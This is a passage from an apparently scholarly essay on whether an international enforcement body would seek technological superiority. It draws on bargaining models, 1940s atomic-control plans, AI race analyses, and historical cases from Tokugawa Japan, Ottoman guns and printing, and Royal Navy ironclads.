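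Suppose, again with invented figures, that an enforcer and a challenger are dividing benefits worth 10 this year and 90 over all later years. A war gives the winner all the remaining benefits, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The challenger would win half the time today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 to it. Once the enforcer completes a new weapon, the challenger's chance of winning falls to 10 per cent. It could then no longer gain by fighting, and the enforcer could keep all 90. The challenger would therefore do better to attack now, even if the enforcer offered it all of this year's 10. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave the challenger 10 now and 40 later to a war, but the enforcer would have no reason to honour it after finishing the weapon.

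A smaller shift in power need not lead to war. If the weapon cut the challenger's chance of winning only to 45 per cent, fighting later would still be worth 30.5, and the enforcer would have to concede that much. With this year's 10, that would give the challenger 40.5, and it would keep the peace. The challenger would also not attack if its losses from war would exceed 40, however far its chance of winning was about to fall. Nuclear retaliation could easily cause losses that large.

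If the enforcer already had the new weapon at the outset, the challenger would have a 10 per cent chance of winning and an attack would be worth nothing. Building a lead can provoke an attack that an established lead would deter, so an enforcer is safer if it receives its weapons as states disarm than if it develops them later. Tabarrok's overseer keeps searching for new weapons, so it would repeatedly give its subjects a reason to strike before it finished the next one.

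The enforcer has the same problem with a state approaching breakout. That state may say it wants the weapon only for defence, but it can't guarantee how it will behave once it has the weapon. The enforcer therefore has a reason to take preventive action, and needs enough force to succeed quickly.

### Inspection can expose a state to attack

Better inspection may not be able to replace better weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that two states could usually save money by agreeing not to arm, but rarely do because the monitoring needed to reveal cheating can also show an enemy where to strike. If one side needs to see more than the other can safely reveal, they reach no agreement. Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, in the great powers' competition between the world wars, and in the nuclear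 rivalry of the Cold War. These cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries.

Schelling recognised the same danger in proposals to store nuclear warheads away from their missiles under international supervision. Once inspectors could visit the stores, the locations would no longer be secret from an attacker.

An enforcer's superiority could make the trade-off worse. Suppose that inspectors can detect cheating if they know the locations of 60 per cent of a state's military sites, and that an attacker could disarm the state if it knew 70 per cent. Any level of access between the two would be acceptable. If the enforcer then develops more accurate missiles and can disarm the state by knowing only 50 per cent, any access sufficient to detect cheating would also is enough to disarm the state. States would admit fewer inspectors, and the enforcer, knowing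 less, would have to prepare for worse surprises. This example extends Coe and Vaynman's argument from rival states to a world body. Such a body might avoid the problem by keeping its inspectors' findings from its commanders, but states would have to believe that it did so.

### Trading technology for restraint

A leader can also offer others benefits for staying out of a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which a laggard gives up one kind of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Their precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nuclear powers share civilian nuclear technology with states that renounce the bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps pass on the knowledge.

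In the model, two states accumulate knowledge through discoveries that arrive at random. Each advance brings some immediate benefit, but some new technologies turn out to harm both sides. The first state to reach a major milestone wins a large prize, and the other suffers a loss. Either state can share its knowledge in any period.

Whether the leader and the laggard can make a deal depends on the gap between them. When ordinary advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade the laggard not to compete if the laggard is far enough behind. When ordinary advances are worth more, and much depends on reaching the milestone first, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to bargain. In some cases where the rewards for being first are high, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. A laggard very close behind presumably won't give up because its chance of winning is too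 good.

Paying the laggard to stop racing works less well than sharing knowledge with it. If the leader promises regular payments, it will stop making them once the laggard can no longer catch up, and the laggard foresees this. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to comply. Stafford and Trager find that the bargain can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

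Only the laggard gives up the dangerous research, so the leader may still be the first to have the weapon. But other states must still be able to challenge the leader, because that threat makes the leader's promises credible. If an enforcer insisted on an unassailable lead, other states would have no reason to accept its terms. The nuclear precedent is encouraging but mixed. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons, and most have not. Stafford and Trager partly credit civilian nuclear assistance, but they note that alliances also helped and that some scholars think the assistance spread weapons technology.

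### Superintelligence as an extreme case

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They borrow two assumptions from people who want the United States to race to build it. One is that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these assumptions, but argue that anyone who accepts them should expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

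A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was complete, hoping that a limited strike would not lead to nuclear war. The leading state could avoid this risk only if its rivals didn't know about the project, didn't understand what was at stake, or believed they could still win. Success would also endanger the leading state's own citizens, because whoever controlled the system would have unprecedented power over them.

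Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, structured like a Stag Hunt. Each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the others to race. This conclusion depends heavily on assuming that states mainly want to survive. A government that would rather dominate than be safe alongside its rivals is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and reassurance alone will not stop it from racing.

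Their remedy is verification, and they are optimistic about it because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the wider economy. This expectation may be wrong, because American companies currently seem more motivated and better able to build powerful AI than the government, as Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint*. If the laboratories building superintelligence also serve ordinary customers, inspectors would have to look inside commercial firms, and states would have more to lose by admitting them.

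Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do if it got far ahead. They doubt that a decisive advantage is technically possible, but rivals might go to war because they feared one. To prevent this, the United States would have to convince them that it would not use its AI to threaten their survival. This would be difficult because leaders and their aims change, and because a penalty for breaking the promise might seem large today but trivial to a government with overwhelming power. An aggressive government could also make the same public promises as a peaceful one, then break them once it had the advantage.

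They have more hope for "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the abuse difficult or impossible instead of only deterring it. Reassurance is also easier when rivals are unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that it would last. The United States then only has to reduce rivals' fear enough to make war unattractive.

A world enforcement body could not rely on this uncertainty. Its weapons would be superior by design, and everyone would know this and expect it to last. The body would therefore have to depend more on foreclosure, for example by giving up weapons that could threaten a state's survival and keeping only those it needed to stop a breakout.

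### When less than superiority serves an enforcer better

An enforcer has the most to gain from superiority when states could rearm within weeks, inspectors would probably miss the first steps, and small forces could not survive a surprise attack. It runs the least risk if it has the lead before states disarm.

A small arsenal may be enough for an enforcement body if its weapons can survive an attack and its threat to use them is credible. Schelling also suggests that if disarmament collapses, the parties could agree to build only minimum deterrent forces, under the inspections already set up for disarmament. An enforcer that could not stop a breakout might supervise this kind of equal rearmament instead of trying to stay ahead of every state.

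Sharing is a better choice when the technology has valuable peaceful uses and the lagging state is close enough to be a threat but not to expect to win. Defence is better still where it works, because it reduces what a cheat could gain and gives the enforcer no means of attack. Vaccines against a banned virus are a fairly clear example, but other cases are harder to classify. Schelling noted that a satellite that warns of an attack can also supply an attacker with targets.

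All of this assumes the enforcer only wants to prevent breakout. If so, it should want fewer weapons as inspection improves and warning times lengthen, and it should welcome defences that make the states it polices harder to conquer. A regime that feared being displaced would have reason to oppose those defences, because they would also protect those states from the regime.

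## Plans for international forces and atomic agencies, 1930s to 1960s

From the 1930s to the 1960s, planners drafted proposals for several international bodies that would police bombers or atomic energy. They had to decide what weapons and knowledge such a body would need, and they usually gave their reasons. They wrote before the bodies existed, so those reasons can't have come from the bodies' officials trying to keep their jobs.

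### Bombers for the League of Nations

Between the world wars, many Europeans expected bombers to destroy cities in the first days of a war. The British politician Stanley Baldwin warned in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". One proposal was to transfer bombers from national air forces to an international one. Also in 1932, the French government proposed a plan of this kind at the disarmament conference in Geneva, under which the heaviest bombers would be reserved for the League of Nations. Trager (2022) notes in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* that Winston Churchill also favoured putting air power under international control. Trager counts these proposals among the few early cases of a broad call to limit the spread of a technology because it was dangerous in itself.

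The League's force would have been superior only because states had given up bombers while it kept them, so it did not need to develop better ones. The weak point was civil aviation, because airlines could convert their aircraft to carry bombs, so the French plan also sought international control of civil flying. Atomic energy later raised the same problem in a worse form, because a country making fuel for power stations would already have done most of the work of making a bomb.

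### An Authority that does the dangerous work itself

In January 1946, the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study the control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Manhattan Project's weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, chaired the group. Their work appeared in March as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report.

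The consultants first tried to find a way to make inspection work, but gave up. According to one estimate they cite, a single uranium enrichment plant run by a national government would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. The job would be dreary and would attract the wrong staff. An agency that only inspected would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The controlling agency therefore had to be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anybody trying to evade it.

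Barnard and colleagues proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium, and do all research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do safer work under licence, such as running small research reactors. This division would make cheating easier to recognise. Any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a warning sign, whereas if states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to find out what the ore was for.

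The Acheson-Lilienthal Report (1946) rejected a complete ban on atomic weapons research. Atomic weapons were so new that nobody knew what else might be possible, and the report described this ignorance as a danger in itself. It therefore called for the proposed Atomic Development Authority to do weapons research, so that if a bomb could be made from a material outside its control, the Authority would know first and could extend the controls. The research might have peaceful by-products, but these were not its main purpose.

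In one place, the consultants asked for more than knowledge, writing that those responsible for preventing atomic war "must be the first to know and to exploit technical advances". The enrichment plants of 1946 were hard to hide because they were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but no law of nature required enrichment plants to be like that. An inspector has to know that a small plant is possible in order to recognise one, but doesn't have to build one. However, the Authority would also have been the world's only large producer of atomic fuel, so it would have wanted cheaper methods.

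Research was also meant to attract good staff. The consultants thought that an agency with only policing to do would attract the sort of men who had once joined the prohibition squads, while a growing technical enterprise might attract the able young people who were joining the airlines. This recruitment plan comes close to building the bureaucratic motive into the agency, since people who join an organisation because it is growing will probably want it to keep growing. The consultants saw some danger of overexpansion and wanted to leave as much work as was safe to individual nations.

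They were not impartial judges of how much research the world needed. Oppenheimer had run the weapons laboratory, and two others came from Monsanto and General Electric, both contractors to the atomic programme. But none of them had a post in the Authority to protect.

### Two reasons to lead the world

The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American proposal to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept most of the consultants' scheme but added punishments for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. It also replaced outright ownership of uranium deposits with a looser "dominion" over them. The Authority would still have the sole right to research atomic explosives, and it had to be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge and development".

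Baruch gave two reasons for this lead. An Authority at the forefront of the field would understand how others could misuse atomic energy, and so could detect such misuse. The lead would also add to its legal authority "the great power inherent in possession of leadership in knowledge". The consultants had used a similar phrase, "the power of knowledge", but they meant the knowledge the Authority's staff would need to notice new dangers.

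Baruch did not explain what kind of power he meant. An agency with the best scientists can win technical arguments and offer help that governments want, but it could also make threats. The first kind of power fits the rest of the speech better. Baruch proposed that states stop making bombs and dispose of those they had, and he did not ask for any to go to the Authority. He justified explosives research in particular only by the need to prevent illicit manufacture and to judge which activities were dangerous.

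The two reasons would still lead an agency to behave differently. To detect misuse, it has to know whatever an evader might try, and it loses nothing if everyone else knows this too. But power that comes from being ahead shrinks when others catch up, so an agency that valued such power would have a reason to keep secrets and discourage research elsewhere, which is the conduct Tabarrok predicts.

In either case, the founders wanted the new body to have the technological lead from the start. Suppose the Authority had been created, and a historian found that in 1960 it ran the world's only laboratory for atomic explosives. This would not be evidence of a displacement motive, since the plan had called for the laboratory. The historian would have to look at what the Authority did beyond its mandate, such as improving weapons its staff already understood or hiding its results.

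### Oppenheimer's small laboratory

On 29 April 1947, Oppenheimer told a committee of the UN commission how much weapons research he had in mind. He named only three fields in which the agency should have a monopoly: atomic explosives, the development of reactors that used large amounts of potentially explosive material, and possibly the use of radioactive waste products as poisons (Oppenheimer 1947, *Functions of the International Agency in Research and Development*).

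He thought even a peaceful world might need to study which materials could explode, how to assemble them and what happened in the explosion, because he could not trust a security system that left such questions unanswered. He saw no reason except "war-like intent" to study fuses, delivery or small gains in efficiency. One or two laboratories "poking around" on the fundamentals would probably be enough, he thought, and the agency might go a decade without finding anything to do on explosives. He expected the agency to have about half a dozen large laboratories and to employ perhaps a tenth of the world's physicists and chemists, mostly on other problems. Some would study how to detect a secret plant from its radioactivity, or a bomb test in a remote place.

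Oppenheimer also wanted the agency to publish what it learned, including about explosives. He thought that such knowledge would be more dangerous if only a few people had it, and that an international body couldn't keep it secret anyway. He would have let national scientists think about bombs and banned only work that needed significant quantities of nuclear fuel, because the agency would know where the fuel was. This is strong evidence against reading the plan as a bid for superiority over potential rivals, since the agency would have kept its control of materials but given up most of its lead in knowledge.

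It is less certain that the laboratory would have stayed so modest. Oppenheimer recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi was somewhat horrified when he arrived at Los Alamos to find that people there were "actually interested in developing atomic weapons". He told the story to show that a laboratory tends to become either wholly scientific or wholly practical. The story also suggests that the staff of a permanent explosives laboratory might not have been content with ten idle years.

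The hydrogen bomb shows how hard it would have been to study the fundamentals without producing a new weapon. In 1946, Barnard and colleagues wrote that nobody could expect to reproduce the sun's nuclear reactions on Earth in the foreseeable future. A year later, Oppenheimer told the UN committee that every scheme he had heard for doing so was unsound, but that the agency should be free to examine a better one. In 1952, the United States set off a thermonuclear explosion hundreds of times more powerful than the one at Hiroshima. An agency that had stopped investigating the question in 1946 would have missed the most important advance in weapons of the following decade. To be sure of the answer, however, it would probably have had to design such a device, and perhaps test it. The knowledge motive can therefore lead an overseer to build a working weapon, though it gives no reason to produce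 the weapon in numbers.

### Plants that any host could seize

The Authority's plants would have stood in countries that could seize them by force, and Barnard and colleagues thought that a United Nations guard could be little more than a token. They proposed to protect the plants and stockpiles by spreading them among countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would gain no advantage over the others. If five countries each hosted a fifth of the plants, a government that seized its share would have as much as any one of the others, and a quarter of what the other four had together. In 1946 all the large plants were in the United States, so other countries had to rely on American good intentions or on secret programmes of their own.

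The plan also called for keeping stockpiles small and, where possible, adding "denaturants" to the fuel to make it hard to use in a bomb. Deudney, in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, connects Oppenheimer's proposal with the writer Jonathan Schell's later idea that states without nuclear weapons might still deter one another because each would be only a few steps from having them.

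Spreading the plants would have ended one country's monopoly, but it would have done so by giving several countries a short route to the bomb. Baruch said that a country starting from nothing might need several years to make a bomb, while one that seized a working plant might need only 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

The United Nations commission later tried to limit the Authority's discretion. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a history written for the US Congress, the commission's second report treated ownership as a trust that the Authority would exercise for all the signatory states. The treaty would set the principles for distributing plants and stockpiles, because the commission thought these decisions too important to world security to leave to the Authority.

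The Authority would also have had no bombs to punish a seizure. Wu found that the consultants had not envisaged an international stockpile. One of them imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" expelling the Authority's staff and taking over a plant. The ruler would need about a year to make a bomb, and in the meantime the other members would go to war with him using conventional weapons and attack the plant first. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, which helps to explain why he insisted on swift punishment without a veto.

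These arrangements poorly suit an overseer whose first aim is to stay in power. Such a regime would want its plants in places it could defend, with guards strong enough to hold them. The consultants thought the Authority or the whole United Nations might collapse, and wanted the states to be evenly placed if that happened. They were willing to make the Authority easy to overthrow so that nobody would gain much by doing so.

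### Why the Authority was never created

The Soviet Union objected to the Authority's power over its members. Andrei Gromyko, its representative, called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said it would lead to interference in the internal life of states. According to *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, a newspaper report of his speech to the Security Council in March 1947, he also expected the control body to have a majority whose goodwill his country could not count on. The Soviet government also feared that inspectors would give American commanders a map of its military targets. Coe and Vaynman later found the same problem in many failed attempts at arms control.

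Gromyko worried about who would control the Authority, not that its staff would develop ambitions of their own. He thought a hostile coalition would be in charge from the first day and would have the use of the Authority's mines and laboratories. This could happen even if the officials were loyal to their mandate. A desire for knowledge among the officials would not have reassured him either, since the coalition could use whatever they discovered.

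The two governments also disagreed about timing. The Soviet Union wanted atomic weapons banned and existing ones destroyed before a control system was set up. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and it set no date. President Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. No other country had the bomb then, and the consultants expected the American position to change greatly only over the next five to twenty years. Truman's letter is therefore clearer evidence of fear of a future rival than anything in the plans for the Authority. But it concerns a government keeping a weapon it already had, and that government was a great power with many other reasons to want one.

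The talks stopped in November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer later described the Baruch Plan as a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement. By the 1950s, geologists had found that uranium was much more common than the planners had believed, so control of the mines would no longer have been enough. The IAEA, founded in 1957, had a far narrower role than the proposed Authority. Nobody can know whether the Authority's officials would have kept to Oppenheimer's programme or asked for more, and the documents are evidence only of what the planners intended.

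### Clark and Sohn's nuclear reserve

Some Americans wanted to go further and give the United Nations its own nuclear weapons. Musto (2020), *Atoms for Police*, traces the history of this idea from 1945 to 1962. The most detailed scheme came from two lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn. Their book *World Peace through World Law* (1966, first published in 1958) sets out amendments to the United Nations Charter that would disarm every state in stages. A world police force of 200,000 to 600,000 professional soldiers would then keep the peace.

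The force would not normally have nuclear weapons. A separate nuclear authority would hold a reserve, and the General Assembly could release weapons from it only if somebody had used nuclear weapons or was about to. Commanders who wanted to seize power would therefore not already have nuclear weapons. This answers part of a worry that Deudney finds among people who wanted to transform world politics after 1945. Some of them rejected a world state because they feared that nobody could stop it from becoming a despotism.

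Clark and Sohn wanted a reserve when Baruch had not, largely because the world had changed since 1946. In 1946 only the United States had bombs, and a secret arsenal elsewhere would have taken years to build. By 1958 three countries had them, and a government could hide a few when it handed over the rest. The reserve would deter any government that had hidden some, much like the small arsenal that Schelling considered for an international force. Neither force would need more advanced weapons. As with the League's bombers, the world body would be ahead because the states had disarmed.

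Clark and Sohn also proposed an agency to manufacture the force's equipment and carry out military research. Of all these plans, this proposal comes closest to the overseer Tabarrok describes, because after disarmament no state could lawfully develop weapons for the agency to match. The agency could still justify research by citing the danger of secret programmes, as the consultants had in 1946. But Oppenheimer's laboratories were to study what was possible and tell everyone, while this agency would also supply an army that could use every improvement.

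## How dominant rulers and navies treated new weapons before 1945

Nobody created the Atomic Development Authority or Clark and Sohn's world police, but several rulers and one navy held a lead in weapons before 1945. Although most of them weren't policing a dangerous technology, they all had a dominant position to lose, so their conduct is some evidence of whether a secure incumbent keeps looking for better weapons.

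### When the challenger stays out

The economic historian Philip Hoffman built his tournament model to explain why Europeans led the world in gunpowder weapons by 1800. Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory, trade or glory. To compete, each must pay a fixed cost b, for instance to set up an army and the taxes that support it. Each then chooses how much military effort to make, at a cost per unit of c1 for the stronger ruler and c2 for the weaker one. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort. If only one ruler pays the fixed cost, he takes the prize without a fight.

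If the two rulers make efforts z1 and z2, the stronger one can expect to gain

P × z1/(z1 + z2) − c1z1 − b.

He adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to his expected winnings, which happens when Pz2/(z1 + z2)² = c1. For the weaker ruler, the condition is Pz1/(z1 + z2)² = c2. Adding the two equations gives

total effort = P/(c1 + c2).

The weaker ruler then wins with probability c1/(c1 + c2). After paying for his effort, he expects to gain P(c1/(c1 + c2))² − b, so he enters only if

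P ≥ b(1 + c2/c1)².

With b = 1, the prize must be at least 4 if the rulers' costs are equal, and at least 16 if the weaker ruler's costs are three times the stronger ruler's.

Effort also produces innovation in this model, because rulers and their gunmakers learn from fighting. Suppose the prize is 16 and c1 is 1. Total effort is 8 if the opponent has the same costs, but only 4 if his costs are three times as high, in which case he just breaks even. If the prize then falls to 15, the weaker ruler does not fight, neither side makes any effort, and weapons stop improving. The stronger ruler is better off, because he gains 14 without a challenger, compared with 8 when he had to fight for a prize of 16.

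So a lopsided contest may produce no arms race at all, and a ruler who is far ahead has no reason to get further ahead. This is close to the opposite of what Tabarrok predicts. But Hoffman's rulers take their costs as given, and a real ruler might spend money beforehand to widen his cost advantage. Suppose the prize is 10 and the weaker ruler's costs are twice as high. The weaker ruler enters, and the stronger one expects to gain about 3.4. If the stronger ruler could first raise the ratio of costs from 2 to 2.2, the challenger would stay out and the stronger ruler would gain 9. He would pay up to about 5.6 for that small improvement, and nothing for any further improvement. With this addition, the model includes a displacement motive, but it disappears once the lead is big enough to discourage challengers.

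### Gun prices in Europe and China

Europe had few lopsided contests. Its states fought almost continuously from the late Middle Ages to 1815, and Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, used weapon prices to look for the effects of this fighting. If guns became cheaper relative to the labour and materials used to make them, gunmakers must have become more productive. Productivity in French artillery rose by about 0.6 per cent a year from 1463 to 1785, so the same inputs yielded about seven times as much artillery by the end. Productivity in large pre-industrial sectors usually grew by no more than 0.1 per cent a year.

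Productivity could grow much faster when a weapon was new. In Frankfurt, productivity in making handguns rose by 3 per cent a year between 1399 and 1431, as metalworkers learned to use less copper. Prices also don't reflect all of the improvement. French infantry fired about ten times as many successful shots per soldier in 1750 as in 1600, mostly because of better loading and bayonets, which let armies replace pikemen with musketeers.

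For China, Hoffman has only two musket prices, from 1619 and 1630. Relative to the cost of food, muskets were three to nine times more expensive there than in England and France. He calls these prices "perhaps too scanty" for firm conclusions, and the higher one may be for a special weapon. Both also date from the last decades of the Ming dynasty, when China was insecure. Xu Guangqi, the official who recorded them, was urging the court to adopt Western guns against the Manchus, who later overthrew the dynasty and ruled as the Qing. The price gap is therefore not evidence of how the Qing behaved once they were dominant.

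The evidence on the Qing is less direct. Both the Ming and the Qing had Jesuit missionaries help them make better cannon. Chinese craftsmen cast the guns at least as skilfully as Europeans, but the Jesuits' books contained designs and tests that European armies had developed through their wars. Expertise in guns spread from Europe to Asia and rarely the other way. One reviewer was convinced by Hoffman's account of China in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, in which taxes were low, defence against nomads took priority over navies, and investment in gunpowder weapons was inconsistent. In *The Gunpowder Age*, the historian Tonio Andrade dates China's worst stagnation to the long peace between about 1760 and the Opium War of 1839, after the Qing had defeated their last serious rival in Central Asia.

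Rivalry explains this pattern better than fear of displacement does. The Ming court looked for better guns when it was losing, and the Qing court let its guns fall behind once no neighbour could threaten it. But rivalry isn't enough to produce innovation. Hoffman notes that south-east Asia in the eighteenth century and Latin America in the nineteenth had plenty of military rivalry but little military innovation.

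Hoffman wanted to know why Europe conquered so much of the world, so he compared it with the other great powers of Eurasia. That comparison suits his question, but it is a poor sample for testing whether powerful regimes seek technological superiority. He also couldn't find the prices needed to estimate productivity growth anywhere in Asia, including Japan. A direct test would first rank regimes by how secure they were, then see what each spent on new weapons.

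### What Tokugawa Japan did with its guns

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, during a long civil war. Japanese commanders soon used them well, and discovered volley fire, in which ranks of musketeers take turns shooting and reloading, about twenty years before western Europeans did. Tokugawa Ieyasu won control of the country in 1600, and his family ruled it as shoguns until 1868.

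In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin described the next two centuries as a case of voluntary disarmament. By his account, the shogunate confined gunmaking to licensed craftsmen, ordered fewer and fewer guns, and let warriors return to the sword. Perrin was thinking of nuclear weapons, and chose Japan because it seemed to prove that a society can give up a weapon.

Later historians dispute much of this. David Howell found that guns were common in Tokugawa villages, where farmers used them against boar and deer, and that officials were often content to register them as farm tools. Regional lords kept their arsenals, and gunnery schools continued to teach. Japan did, however, stop using guns in battle and did little to improve them.

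Howell's version makes Japan a better test of Tabarrok's argument than Perrin's does. The shogunate was about as close to an oversight regime as any government of the period. It had real potential rivals in the lords, some of whose families had fought against Ieyasu, and it dealt with them mainly by suppressing them. In 1615 it limited each lord to one castle, and in 1635 it banned the lords from building large ships. It also made them leave their wives and heirs in the capital as hostages. It acted like a regime that feared displacement. By the fourth step of Tabarrok's argument, it should then have developed better guns than the lords had, but it didn't. It stayed in power for more than two centuries by holding everyone back, including itself.

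It is less clear that the shogunate chose to let its guns stagnate. Japan saw almost no large battles between 1638 and the 1860s, and in Hoffman's model weapons don't improve when nobody fights. Either peace or deliberate policy would have left Japan with old matchlocks. To distinguish between these explanations, a historian would need cases in which someone offered the shogunate a better gun and officials turned it down or kept it for themselves.

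The policy failed when outsiders arrived. After American warships entered Edo Bay in 1853, the shogunate lifted its ban on large ships and began to buy foreign weapons, an example of the rivalry motive. The lords bought them too, and in 1868 an alliance led by the Satsuma and Chōshū domains overthrew the shogunate with the help of Western rifles. A world government would face no foreign arms dealers, so suppression might work for it even longer than it did for the Tokugawa.

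### Ottoman guns and Ottoman printing

The Ottoman sultans adopted firearms much faster than they approved printing in Turkish, a difference that a general dislike of novelty can't explain. They first encountered firearms in the 1380s, and within a few decades some of the Janissaries, their standing infantry, were using them. By the middle of the sixteenth century most Janissaries carried guns. The first officially approved press for Ottoman Turkish, which was written in Arabic script, began printing in Istanbul only in 1729, almost three centuries after Gutenberg.

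Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, explain the difference by the effect of each technology on the sultan's hold over taxpayers. In their model, a ruler decides how widely to allow a new technology. Output is proportional to θ, which is 1 if he bans the technology and higher the more freely people use it. The share of output he can collect in tax is proportional to e^(γθ). If γ is positive, the technology strengthens his authority, and if it is negative, it weakens it. His revenue is therefore proportional to

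θe^(γθ),

which grows with θ only while 1 + γθ is above zero.

Suppose free use would double output, so θ could rise to 2. The ruler allows the technology without limits if γ is above −0.5 and bans it if γ is below −1. Between those values he permits some uses and forbids others. At γ = −0.8, he limits use so that θ rises only to 1.25, and the economy gets a quarter of the possible gain. The ruler in Acemoglu and Robinson's model could only permit or forbid a technology, so this model comes closer to how governments regulate.

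Guns had a positive γ because soldiers also collected taxes. Provincial cavalrymen took their taxes directly from the peasants, and around 1603 almost two thirds of the men who bought the right to collect other taxes had a military background. Printing threatened another source of the sultan's support, the religious scholars. They taught in person, and students earned the right to pass on a text by reading it aloud to a teacher. The scholars' authority helped the sultan raise taxes. In the sixteenth century, his chief jurist ruled that a tithe, literally a tenth, could lawfully take up to half the crop. Coşgel and colleagues argue that if people could learn from cheap books instead of from scholars, the scholars would lose their authority over the public and the sultan would lose revenue. They add that sultans tolerated Jewish presses from 1493 and Armenian presses from the 1560s, neither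 of which printed in Arabic characters, and allowed printing in Turkish after the scholars had lost much of their standing and local notables had become another source of support.

An earlier version of the argument, *Guns and Books* (Cosgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2009), comes closer to the displacement motive. It argues that guns made revolt less worthwhile for the sultan's subjects, while printing would have made revolution more likely and more rewarding. The later version mainly emphasizes tax revenue. Fear of losing either revenue or the throne would have led a sultan to accept guns and restrict printing, so his different treatment of the two can't show which concern mattered more.

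Historians also disagree about whether there was a ban, and without one the case loses its best evidence of suppression. Many books repeat that Sultan Bayezid II outlawed printing in 1485 and that his son renewed the order on pain of death. Coşgel and colleagues concede that nobody has found these decrees. They infer a restriction from other evidence, chiefly the wording of the permission that the printer İbrahim Müteferrika obtained in the 1720s, which suggests that something had stood in his way. Kathryn Schwartz, in an essay whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), traces the belief in a ban to a few early modern European accounts. She thinks we shouldn't even ask why the Ottomans took so long to adopt printing, because asking this treats Europe's experience as the normal one. Demand may also have been weak, since Ottoman presses published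 only 33 books in Turkish in the rest of the century after Müteferrika got his permission.

The sultans' interest in guns is weak evidence that they feared displacement, because they were fighting Venice, the Habsburgs and Safavid Iran, and those rivalries would explain it just as well. The late spread of firearms to the provincial cavalry is stronger evidence. It happened partly because early guns were awkward on horseback, but also because the central government wanted to limit the spread of weapons in the countryside. A government concerned only with foreign enemies would have armed its cavalry as soon as the guns were good enough. The sultans apparently wanted to keep guns with troops they controlled and away from people who might rebel, as a ruler who feared displacement would.

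Coşgel and colleagues chose guns and printing because the contrast between them was already famous and puzzling. A stronger test would cover every important technology that reached Istanbul in those centuries, including clocks, mills and ship designs, and check whether the sultans welcomed the ones that helped them rule and resisted the others.

### The Royal Navy lets France go first

Britain was the dominant naval power of the nineteenth century, and from 1817 it aimed to keep a fleet as strong as the next two navies combined. Its lead consisted of wooden battleships, many of them new or newly converted to steam, so a better type of ship would reduce the value of that fleet.

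Sir Baldwin Walker, the Surveyor of the Navy, who was in charge of ship design, explained the policy in an 1858 memorandum to the Admiralty. He had often advised against any change that would force Britain to buy a new and expensive type of warship, because it already had so many of the old type. But he thought Britain would have to match any formidable new ship that a foreign power built. His reason for avoiding change is the replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described a century later.

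Iron armour had worked well on floating batteries in the Crimean War, and in March 1858 France ordered the Gloire and two sister ships, the first seagoing ironclads. Lambert shows in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865* that the Admiralty had its own design for a wooden-hulled ironclad by that same month but did not want to start an arms race. It was content to let the French go first because British shipyards could outbuild them whenever necessary. In May 1859 it ordered HMS Warrior, which was larger and had an iron hull. France responded the next month by ordering two bigger ironclads.

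The British didn't build an ironclad until a rival had ordered one, whereas a navy that wanted the greatest possible superiority would have built one as soon as the design was ready. Even after ordering the ironclad Warrior, they hedged. The new Admiralty board of 1859 ordered three more wooden battleships, partly because Warrior hadn't yet been to sea. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, also suspected that better guns might soon make armour useless. In early 1861, The Spectator's *Mr. Russell on Iron War Ships* remarked that the Admiralty had "partially followed the lead of the French Emperor". The next class also followed French building. According to *Policy Pitfalls of Great Britain's Early Ironclads*, Walker drew it up after the Admiralty had noted that France was building ten more ironclads.

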